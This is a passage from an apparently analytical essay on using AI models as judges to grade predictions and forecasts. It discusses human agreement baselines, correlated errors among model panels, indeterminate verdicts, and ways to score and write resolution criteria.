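| HealthBench | Does an answer meet a criterion? | 186 physicians, usually 2 per case | Macro-F1 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0.709 |
| JHealthBench-L | The same, in Japanese | 2 physicians per case | Macro-F1 | 0.756 | 0.795 to 0.851, against settled verdicts |
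| GDPval | Which piece of work is better? | Usually 3 professionals | Agreement, half credit for ties | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Answer matching | Does an answer match the official one? | 2 researchers | Scott's pi | Nearly perfect | About the same |
| Sage | Did Asimov's prediction come true? | Arb's scores only | Same score | No figure | 7 of 10 |

Researchers often treat human agreement as an upper limit on how well an AI judge can do. Borgohain and Mariathas, for example, argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mainly reflects disagreement among the physicians rather than a weakness in the model.

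An AI judge can match individual physicians more often than they match each other, but it can't match them every time. When two physicians disagree on a case, any verdict the judge gives will match exactly one of them. If physicians agree on 77.5% of cases and disagree on 22.5%, a judge can at best match every verdict in the first group and half the verdicts in the second, for a maximum of 77.5% + 11.25% = 88.75%.

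This arithmetic also shows that "as good as a physician" is a low standard. A judge that matches individual physicians 77.5% of the time must contradict two physicians on about one in seven of the cases where they agree, and a third physician would do so just as often. Every judge gets the same credit on cases where the two physicians disagree, so its total doesn't measure how sensibly it handled those cases, which matter most for vague predictions.

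#### Why a better judge can look worse

Agreement with people also rewards a judge for sharing their mistakes. Suppose 100 predictions all have a correct verdict. Ten contain a misleading phrase that leads every human grader to the wrong answer. On the other 90, each person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Here is how three graders would compare with a randomly chosen person:

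| Grader | Agreement with a person | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 84% | 81% |
| An AI judge that is always right | 81% | 100% |
| An AI judge that makes only the 10 shared mistakes | 91% | 90% |

The perfect judge scores below human performance on the usual test, and the flawed one scores above it. Models could easily pick up mistakes that people share, because they learn from human writing and developers often adjust them to match human verdicts, as Spicer did.

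The criteria themselves can be wrong. In one of Hisada and colleagues' conversations, a user has chest pain. Under the original criterion, written for Brazil, an answer earned credit for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. When the team translated the criterion into Japanese without changing the number, none of 54 AI answers earned the credit. After they changed the number to 119, which reaches an ambulance in Japan, 48 did. A physician and an AI judge who both followed the translated criterion would have agreed perfectly while denying credit for the right advice.

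#### The case for an AI judge that reduces noise

Arguably, an AI judge only needs to grade better than the person who would otherwise do the job. A single expert's verdict depends partly on which expert is chosen. If an AI judge's grades are closer to the average of a large panel than a typical expert's are, using it makes a forecaster's score depend less on luck. It can also grade every forecaster in a contest, so that none of them gets a stricter grader than the others.

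A judge doesn't need special insight to agree with graders more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 80% of careful graders would mark a certain prediction true. Two careful graders picked at random would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would agree with a random grader 80% of the time.

There is some evidence that models grade open-ended material more reliably than people. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of medical tasks in which a jury of language models had an intraclass correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. They attribute this small difference to the models' greater consistency, not better judgment. A jury also combines several opinions, which would make clinicians' ratings more reliable too.

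The argument is strongest when a prediction has a correct verdict that people miss through carelessness or bad luck, because then the majority is usually right. It is weaker for predictions that are truly vague. If a futurist made 50 predictions that 80% of graders would each call true, a human grader would typically mark about 40 true. A judge that always sided with the majority would mark all 50 true every time, and its record wouldn't show that a fifth of careful readers disagreed with each verdict.

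Armstrong's grades of Kurzweil's 2019 predictions could be used to test how much noise a model removes when grading vague predictions, because about 29 people graded each statement. If one volunteer's reliability is about 0.5, that volunteer's grades should correlate at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the average of a very large panel. The average of three volunteers should reach about 0.87. A model that also reached 0.87 would be as good a substitute for the panel as the average of three volunteers. Armstrong published the grades in 2020, so they may be in a model's training data. The test would also have to compare average grades, because a judge that added a point to every grade would have the same correlation.

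## Why AI judges can agree and still be wrong

People who don't trust a single AI judge often ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three graders are each right 88% of the time, the estimate for Lehner's graders, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.88³ + 3 × 0.88² × 0.12 = 0.96

If three graders were each wrong 12% of the time and their mistakes were independent, taking the majority vote would cut the error rate to 4%. Five such graders would cut it to about 1.4%. But if the graders always made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong 12% of the time.

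Real panels fall somewhere in between. Researchers describe where with the correlation between two graders' errors, written ρ. It is 0 if the graders' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items. The effective number of votes from n graders is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When judges' errors are correlated, the average of n verdicts is as noisy as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.39 are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here.

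The table below applies the formula to three graders who are each 88% accurate. It assumes that all three give the same verdict on a fraction ρ of predictions, as if they had copied it, and make independent errors on the rest.

| Error correlation | Effective votes | Two graders agree | Majority is right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 79% | 96% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 84% | 94% | 3.1% |
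| 0.5 | 1.5 | 89% | 92% | 6.1% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 95% | 90% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 88% | 12% |

As the graders' errors become more correlated, the graders agree more often, but the majority is right less often. Someone who saw only the verdicts would probably trust the least accurate panel most, because its graders agree the most.

Three common ways to get more verdicts from AI judges are to ask the same model again, reword the prompt, and ask models from other companies. Asking again can reveal random mistakes, rewording can reveal mistakes that depend on the phrasing, and asking other models can reveal mistakes specific to one model. If every model makes the same mistake, none of these methods will reveal it.

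### The same model asked twice

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a model's choices differed from its most common choice. The models never changed their choice on about a third of the questions, but on 28% of the questions they chose differently from their most common choice more than a fifth of the time.

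The two answers were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the models may have had little basis for choosing between them. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers, which could have caused some of the changes.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent each model was across its own runs. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 when the models checked whether a summary matched its article, and from 0.27 to 0.56 when they compared two chatbot conversations. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent on both tasks, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations.

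Taking the majority of the three runs raised accuracy on the summaries by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Removing the randomness from the models' output made them more consistent, but their accuracy stayed about the same as in a typical single run.

Running a model several times and taking the majority verdict helps only if the model is usually right. If a model gives the wrong verdict on a question 70% of the time, the majority of three runs will be wrong 78% of the time.

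Averages of repeated scores can look very reliable for the same reason. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.75 for one run and 0.94 for the average of five. This shows that five more runs of Gemini would produce similar average scores, but another grader might score the solutions very differently.

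Asking a model the same question repeatedly can miss most of its disagreements with the official answer. Wen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. Its answer varied on only 11, but it differed from UMA's official answer on 31. Claude must have given the same answer every time on at least 20 of those 31. If UMA was right on those questions, asking Claude again would not have revealed its errors.

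### The same question in different words

A model that changes its verdict after someone rewords the prompt might have changed it anyway. To separate the two effects, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, sent each item to a judge twice with one wording and twice with another. They then measured how much less often the judge agreed with itself across wordings than on exact repeats. They tested 25 judges on 880 items:

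| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Pick the answer that people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

The yes-or-no task is the closest to grading a prediction. One of its prompts asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". Nobody independently checked that each pair of prompts asked for the same judgment, though these two seem nearly the same.

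Much of the larger loss on summaries came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A model that graded Kurzweil's predictions on Armstrong's five-point scale might therefore switch between "true" and "weakly true" just because the prompt changed.

A judge can also become much less repeatable when it runs inside an agent, as AI resolvers do. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its summary ratings 99.8% of the time when the researchers called it directly, but only 68.4% of the time inside an agent program. On the yes-or-no task, the figure fell from 100% to 91%. The program sent items in batches of 50 and didn't let the researchers control the randomness of the output, and either could have contributed to the drop. This comparison covers only one model, but it is a good reason to test a resolver in the software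 that will run it.

Other studies found that wording matters, but their designs make the size of the effect harder to judge. Yagubyan tried an equivalent prompt on ten questions with both models, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen model gave the same verdict on 92% of 299 conversations after researchers told it to reason before answering. Some of the other 8% could have changed by chance, because the comparison didn't include repeat runs of the same prompt. The model agreed with other models 77% to 90% of the time.

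### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

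With a yes-or-no verdict, two wrong judges always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same items. Several studies from 2026 measured this. The last column of this table uses the formula for effective votes:

| Study | Judges | Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models from 7 families | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 |
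| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 combinations of model and prompt | Are the labels on shop products right? | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 5 small open-weight models, 2 prompts each | Which answer is better? | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Which answer is better? | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kota | 3 models from 3 companies | Did a market's event happen? | 0.60 | 1.4 |

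Kohli's nine judges all gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The majority was right on 72.0% of all 1,000 items, about the same as the best single judge, which scored 71.8%. On two similar sets of items, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

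*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer.

These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, since nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the correct answers. Someone who picked a judge at random could easily do worse than the majority. In *SynthAVE*, the panel beat every member, so a panel with only 2.6 effective votes can still be worth using.

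Hossain and colleagues warn against using the effective number of votes to predict a panel's accuracy. On 400 pairs of answers, a panel of 11 strong and weak models had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had only 1.4 effective votes, but its majority was right 93.3% of the time. The three models were individually much more accurate, and this outweighed their shared errors.

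Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong on 4% of the pairs, judges that each scored 92% against it would show an error correlation of about 0.43 even if their own errors were independent. So the correlation of 0.56 is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it looks.

Kota's results are harder to explain this way, because a market's official outcome is usually public. The three models were unanimous on 978 of the 1,189 Kalshi questions and wrong on about 114 of those. Independent errors would have produced about 7 unanimous mistakes. The majority was right 82.9% of the time, compared with about 91% if the errors had been independent.

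These unanimous mistakes made up more than half of the majority's 203 errors. Someone who checked only the questions where the models disagreed would have missed every unanimous mistake.

### What FutureSearch's splits imply

FutureSearch's resolver used three agents running on the same model. Its published results allow a rough test of whether their errors were independent.

The two agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 of 1,499 questions. Assuming independent errors, the formula that turned 79% agreement into 88% accuracy for Lehner's graders gives each agent an error rate of 2.4%. Pairs with different prompts disagreed on 100 to 102 questions, which gives an error rate of about 3.5%.

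If each agent is independently wrong with probability e, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. At these error rates, the majority would be wrong on roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of questions, or between two and six in the whole set.

The expert who checked 100 questions found two wrong yes-or-no verdicts and two missed annulments. The sample is small, and the expert could have been mistaken about one of them. Still, if the majority were wrong only 0.2% to 0.4% of the time, the expert would have had about a 1% to 5% chance of finding two or more wrong verdicts among the 97 questions they could answer.

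The tiebreaker, Claude Opus 4.5, complicates this comparison because it overruled the majority on roughly 30 questions, including five that it annulled. If the majority was wrong on only two to six questions, Opus must have replaced about 20 correct verdicts with wrong ones. That would add about 1.3 percentage points to the error rate, enough to explain much of what the expert found. But the majority seems more likely to have been wrong more often than independence implies, because Bosse and colleagues found that Opus researched questions more carefully.

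The missed annulments are better evidence of shared error, and the tiebreaker can't explain them. The three Gemini agents would have annulled nothing, so all three were wrong on every question that needed it. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 1.1% to 8.4% of the questions needed annulling. Even the low end is about 16 questions, well above the two to six mistakes we would expect if the agents erred independently.

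So the agents' high rate of agreement is weak evidence about whether a question should have been annulled. Giving one agent a different prompt didn't fix this. Agreement fell only from 95.3% to 93.3%, and the agent with the new prompt also annulled nothing.

### Where shared errors come from

AI judges can make the same mistake when they rely on the same evidence. Kota's three models shared their sources, so they all missed the same facts, such as Glen Powell hosting *Saturday Night Live*. FutureSearch's agents did their own research, but three searches for an obscure sanctions notice can easily return the same unhelpful pages. Models that searched different databases might share fewer errors, but none of these studies tested that.

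AI judges can also agree on a wrong answer because they interpret the rules the same way. Another Kalshi question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The models had sources that put the House bill's cuts at about $625 billion and said the Senate bill would add more than $200 billion to that. All three models noted this but answered no because no source said that a bill had become law. The official answer was yes.

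Judges can also reach the same wrong verdict for different reasons. Three models were asked whether "Star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album, meaning the word in her lyrics. One model thought Star was a performer. The other two looked for the word and reported that their sources didn't mention it. All three wrongly answered no.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that written criteria can lead judges to make the same errors. Three language models judged 84 cases that one grading model had confidently got wrong, and they repeated its mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance. One explanation is that the wording of a criterion clearly pointed to one answer while the official label gave another, in which case the label may be wrong.

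Models from the same family are trained similarly and share more errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding a new prompt. But family explains only part of the overlap. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

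Companies train their models on much of the same public text, which may explain why models from different companies share errors. These studies can't confirm this, because they measured the models' errors without varying their training data. Asking the models to reason step by step doesn't seem to make them more independent. In Kohli's test, it raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

AI judges make some of the same mistakes because some items are harder than others. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve.

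**AI judges may share a default meaning for a vague word.** This is probably the most important source of shared error in grading a futurist's predictions, and the least studied. Suppose every model takes "widely available" to mean "on sale in most rich countries". The models would agree, even if many people read the phrase more strictly. Rewording the instructions might not reveal the problem, because the vague phrase is in the prediction itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues changed only the instructions.

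### Do people share errors too?

People also share errors. Several of Armstrong's volunteers wrongly marked Kurzweil's prediction about hard disks as true. The volunteers came from online forums, so they may have had similar views about technology.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) provides some evidence that AI judges are less independent of one another than people are. In the study, 36 people and several AI judges rated chatbot responses that contained advertising. GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with the group's average than those of 29 of the 36 people did. But adding more people to a committee brought its average much closer to that of the people outside it, while averaging several AI judges helped only modestly.

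Kohli compared people and AI judges more directly, using items that 100 people had labeled. Ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of items, while the nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. By the same formula, the correlation between errors was about 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges.

However, this comparison favors people, because Kohli took the majority verdict of the 100 people as the correct answer. The test therefore counts any error that most of them shared as correct.

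## Predictions with more than one defensible verdict

Kohli treated the majority verdict as correct, which is reasonable if the minority made a mistake. But when a prediction is indeterminate, the minority may have read it in a different, equally defensible way.

One prediction in Lehner's study was that outside actors would "not be a major driver of violence in Iraq" between January 2007 and July 2009. Suppose two graders agree that foreign governments armed some militias, foreign fighters carried out some bombings, and Iraqis did most of the killing. One grader thinks "major driver" means anything that made the violence much worse, and marks the prediction false. The other thinks it means a cause without which the violence would have died down, and marks the prediction true.

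The original intelligence estimate favors the second reading, because it argued that Iraq's sectarian conflict was self-sustaining. But Lehner and colleagues didn't show graders the estimate, and even that passage doesn't define how much influence counts as major.

The study's graders answered "false" and "I don't know", and the team's rule made the final grade "false". Readers had put the forecast's probability at 0.83, so the gap between the forecast and the outcome was 0.83. A verdict of "true" would have made it 0.17. The average gap across the five graded events that the team printed as examples was 0.28, and changing this one verdict would reduce it to 0.15.

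*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two sources of indeterminacy. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. Heinlein's line about space travel was mostly ambiguous, so the rest of the essay helped a lot to clarify it. "Major driver" is vague, so extra context helps less.

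People can also agree about the details and still disagree about the overall verdict. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared pairs of AI answers. On the 21 pairs where they disagreed about the winner, they agreed 92.8% of the time about individual qualities but only 57.6% of the time about which answer was better. For 21 AI judges, on pairs selected in a similar way, the figures were 84.3% and 49.8%. Some of the disagreement between AI judges was about the facts rather than how to weigh them. When two AI judges picked different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

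### What a single verdict leaves out

Most grading forms require one verdict, and researchers often treat the majority verdict as the truth. Nine graders who split 5–4 then produce the same label as nine who all agree. If an AI judge agrees with the four, researchers mark it wrong even though its reading is reasonable.

This can make the better of two judges look worse. Suppose nine people grade 100 predictions. On 70, only one verdict is defensible, and all nine give it. The other 30 are indeterminate, and people split 5–4 on each.

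| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority on the 70 clear predictions | 70 | 60 |
| Matches the majority on the 30 indeterminate ones | 12 | 28 |
| Agreement with the majority | 82% | 88% |
| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | 85% | 76% |
| Defensible verdicts | 100% | 90% |

Judge A makes no clear mistakes and Judge B makes ten, but B ranks higher when judges are scored against the majority verdict, because it tends to interpret vague wording the way most graders did. A ranks higher when judges are scored by their average agreement with individual graders. If the graders split 5–4 on a prediction, a judge earns 5/9 of a point for siding with the majority and 4/9 for siding with the minority, so B gains little by matching the majority's interpretation.

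Keeping every grader's verdict is therefore an easy improvement, but it doesn't always show which verdicts the graders consider defensible. If nine people all answer "false", they may think that only "false" is defensible, or they may think that both verdicts are defensible and share a habit of answering "false" when they have to choose.

### Letting graders accept both verdicts

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking each grader to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Suppose ten people grade the "major driver" prediction this way. Four accept only "false", three accept only "true" and three accept both. In total, 70% accept "false" and 60% accept "true".

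If these graders each had to pick one verdict, and those who accept both were equally likely to pick either, we would expect 55% "false" and 45% "true". A group in which everyone accepts only one verdict could produce the same figures. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out from single verdicts which ones the graders found acceptable unless the form has an option for every combination of acceptable verdicts. For a true-or-false question, that means adding "maybe" and telling graders to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

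The "I don't know" option on Lehner's form came close to this, but the team ignored it whenever another grader gave a verdict.

To test an AI judge, one also asks it several times which verdicts are acceptable, then adds up the squared differences between its acceptance rates and the human rates. A lower score means closer agreement with people. If the human rates were 70% for "false" and 60% for "true", a judge that accepted "false" 90% of the time and "true" 20% of the time would score (0.7 − 0.9)² + (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.20.

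Guerdan and colleagues tried this with nine models on 11 tasks, such as judging whether a summary was fluent or a comment was toxic. They picked the best judge for each task by various measures of agreement, then checked how well each chosen judge made practical decisions, such as which comments to block. Judges chosen by their agreement with single verdicts performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge of toxicity but ranked seventh when the researchers compared single verdicts.

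Rankings changed because models differ in how they choose when two answers seem reasonable. On the fluency task, the researchers estimated that a model that had given the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

The 31% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The datasets contained only single verdicts from people, so the researchers simulated which other verdicts those people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions. They also defined a good practical decision in terms of acceptable verdicts, which favors their method. On some tasks, the usual measures still picked the best judge.

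The method is still practical for grading predictions, because collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 items gave nearly the full benefit in the simulations. When only single verdicts were available, comparing the shares of each verdict worked better than comparing majority verdicts.

### Do AI judges reproduce the split?

Models tend to disagree with one another about the same items that divide people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts for each. The three researchers and 13 models each classified every text. Two models picked at random disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the researchers were unanimous, and about 24% of the time on texts where the researchers split.

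Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning that people may disagree too. But models are a poor guide to how many people would take each side. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used three tests made up of language questions, each answered by 100 people. Most questions were about whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the share of 32 models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. The models' shares were about as accurate as those from 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people on the three tests. They project that adding more similar models, however many, would raise these figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

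One likely reason is that each model gave only its single best answer, so the panel can be unanimous even when many people disagree.

Asking a model what share of people would give each answer predicts how people split better than asking it the same question repeatedly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two approaches on hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. Asking for the share gave a closer match to the human split in more than 90% of comparisons. Repeated answers were better at predicting the majority verdict, which is the usual test, so a method can do well on that test and still match the split poorly.

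Even the better approach did poorly on the most divided items, where between a third and half of people were in the minority. The models' estimates were off by an average of 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and prompt. Answering "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points, though that strategy requires knowing that the items are divisive, which the models often failed to detect.

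Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did better than ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons on these items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that it was usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), the form included the option "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common disagreement with a person was that the model chose this option and the person took a side. FutureSearch's Gemini agents, by contrast, never annulled a question. How often a model gives an uncertain answer may depend on the options and instructions it receives as well as on the question.

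### Agreement by choosing a meaning

Clearer rules can remove some of these disagreements. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues wrote more detailed definitions and classified the same texts again. Agreement among the three researchers (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Having written the new rules and seen the texts before probably helped them. But several models, which had neither advantage, also came to agree with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. This is some of the most direct evidence that unclear wording causes disagreement.

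New rules for grading an old prediction, however, can produce agreement by giving the author's words a meaning the author never chose. If graders defined a "major driver" as the cause of at least a quarter of deaths, they might all agree, but they would be grading a different claim. When the original wording allows several meanings, someone still has to decide how to score it.

### Three ways to score an indeterminate prediction

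Suppose nine people grade the "major driver" prediction and split 5–4, with five answering "false". These are the possible Brier scores for the forecast of 0.83:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Take the majority verdict | 0.69 |
| Annul the prediction | None |
| Average the scores under the nine verdicts | 0.40 |
| Score under each reading | 0.03 if true, 0.69 if false |

#### Annulling it

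Annulment is simple, and nobody wins or loses because of an arbitrary ruling. The remaining scores keep their ordinary meaning. Annulment suits forecasting tournaments, where the organizer writes the questions and everyone answers the same ones.

Annulling disputed predictions is much less suitable for a futurist's track record, because the futurist chose the words. Suppose two futurists each make 100 predictions, half of which come true. The first writes precisely and scores 50%. The second writes so vaguely that graders can't agree about 30 of the failures. If the graders annul those, the second futurist scores 50 out of 70, or 71%.

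The arguable cases are likely to be mostly partial failures, because bold predictions fall short more often than they come true. Vague wording could also keep a futurist from getting credit for some successes, though. Leaving out Arb's middle category, as Karnofsky did, gave all three science fiction writers higher accuracy than counting those predictions as wrong.

Publishing the number of annulled predictions next to the score would make this easier to notice. Graders should also wait for the outcome before annulling a prediction. Annulling all of Kurzweil's vaguely worded predictions in advance would have thrown out the ones about virtual reality that everyone later marked false.

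#### Averaging the verdicts

If four of nine graders answer "true", one can record the outcome as 4/9, or 0.44. Using every verdict makes the score depend less on which grader was chosen. Unlike a majority vote, it also distinguishes a 5–4 split from a 9–0 split.

There are two ways to calculate the score, and they create different incentives. One is to average the Brier scores under each verdict, as in the table. The other is to square the gap between the forecast and the fraction, which gives (0.83 − 0.44)² = 0.15. For a forecast f and a fraction y, the two are related by

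y(1 − f)² + (1 − y)f² = (f − y)² + y(1 − y)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so if all forecasters answer the same questions, both methods rank them the same way. But if forecasters write their own predictions, squaring the gap rewards vagueness. Someone could write a prediction that divides graders evenly, give it a 50% chance, and receive a perfect score of 0. Averaging the Brier scores would give that forecast 0.25, the same as any other forecast of 50%.

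A more basic objection is that a fractional outcome changes what a forecast is about. The best forecast becomes the share of graders the forecaster expects to answer "true". Someone who knew exactly what would happen in Iraq should have forecast 44%. A reader who wants to know what will happen can't tell whether a forecast of 70% means a 70% chance of an undisputed success or near certainty about an event that 70% of graders would call a success.

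The fraction also depends on who does the grading, as the two groups of volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 showed. It is imprecise when there are few graders: if people in general are evenly divided, the share among nine graders will typically be off by about 17 percentage points. Averaging also counts mistakes as if they were interpretations of the prediction, so it would give Kurzweil partial credit for the volunteers' errors about hard disks.

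An AI judge would be a risky substitute for a large panel here. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), models asked to estimate how people would divide over offensive posts often gave all-or-nothing answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that, on one set of criteria, the typical AI judge's scores varied less than half as much as people's.

#### Reporting a range

The remaining option is to score the prediction under each defensible reading and publish both results. Nakamura and colleagues propose a version of this for averages. They count every ambiguous item as 0 to get the lowest possible average, then as 1 to get the highest.

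In Lehner's study, 61.5% of the graded events were true. Counting the 50 ungraded events as all false or all true puts the share for all 237 events between 49% and 70%. This range is only a rough illustration, because some of those 50 events may have lacked evidence rather than a clear meaning, and "major driver" was graded but probably shouldn't have been. Treating a clear item as ambiguous only makes the range wider than necessary, but missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating doubtful cases as ambiguous.

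The range of a forecaster's possible scores can be too wide to rank them against others. For a Brier score, an indeterminate prediction with a forecast of f adds |2f − 1| to the width of the range, which is 0.66 for a forecast of 0.83. Comparing two forecasters' ranges overstates the uncertainty about their ranking, because any one reading applies to both of them. It is better to calculate the difference between their scores under each reading.

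The earlier pair of forecasters said 0.9 and 0.8 about events with a 90% chance of happening. The first leads by an average of 0.01 on each clear prediction. On an indeterminate one, the first leads by 0.03 if the verdict is "true" and trails by 0.17 if it is "false". If up to five out of 100 predictions are indeterminate, the first forecaster should stay ahead whatever verdicts those predictions get. With six, either forecaster could come out ahead, depending on the verdicts.

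This calculation allows the worst combination of readings, including some that no sensible grader would adopt together. A grader can get a narrower range by applying one strict reading to the whole list and then one generous reading, much as Luu did with Yegge's predictions. Writing down both readings takes work, and people may still disagree about which readings are defensible. But for a futurist's track record, a range is fairer than annulment because vague predictions widen the range instead of being left out of the result.

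## How to design and check a grading procedure that uses AI

It is easier to prevent an indeterminate prediction than to score one, so the most useful work on a grading procedure happens before the predicted event. Researchers have tested several of the later steps separately, mostly on material other than forecasts, but nobody seems to have tested a whole procedure on vague predictions.

### Writing the criteria

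Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Under this test, a question is too vague if someone who could see the future couldn't say definitively how it should resolve. *‘Operationalizable’ questions* gives the example "Will the US decline as a world power?", which fails because someone could know every future fact about American trade and military spending and still not know what counts as decline.

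FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a smaller example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. Someone writing in 2025 could have asked instead, "By December 31, 2026, will any adult be able to book and pay for a Waymo ride in Greater London with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's website?"

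A clairvoyant could answer this, and so could a grader with a copy of the website. But the rewrite loses some of the meaning of "expand". Five cars on a few streets would count as much as a service covering the whole city, and a year of tests with hundreds of cars wouldn't count at all. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a precise question can miss what its author wanted to know, and a token launch would be such a pathway. Asking separately about the announcement, the permit and the paid rides recovers part of the lost meaning.

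Criteria that pass the clairvoyance test still have to say what evidence counts, because a clairvoyant would know about a secret nuclear agreement but a grader wouldn't. Even then, the source they name can be wrong. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, from a16z crypto, describes a market that used the federal personnel office's website to determine when a US government shutdown ended. Donald Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until November 13, so traders who had picked the right day lost.

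On some topics, a vague prediction can't be rewritten for objective grading without losing too much of its meaning. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. This method can be used to score forecasts about long-range scenarios that are hard to grade objectively, though it measures knowledge of other forecasters as well as of the world.

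People who grade old predictions can still write their criteria before looking up what happened, even after the event. This should limit hindsight bias, although the case for it rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

### Fixing the AI judge in advance

The a16z crypto article is by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm, and advises startups and blockchain projects. The firm invests in crypto companies, which could benefit from Hall's proposal for committed AI judges:

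1. The person who creates a market chooses the resolution criteria, an exact model version, a prompt and the sources the model may use.
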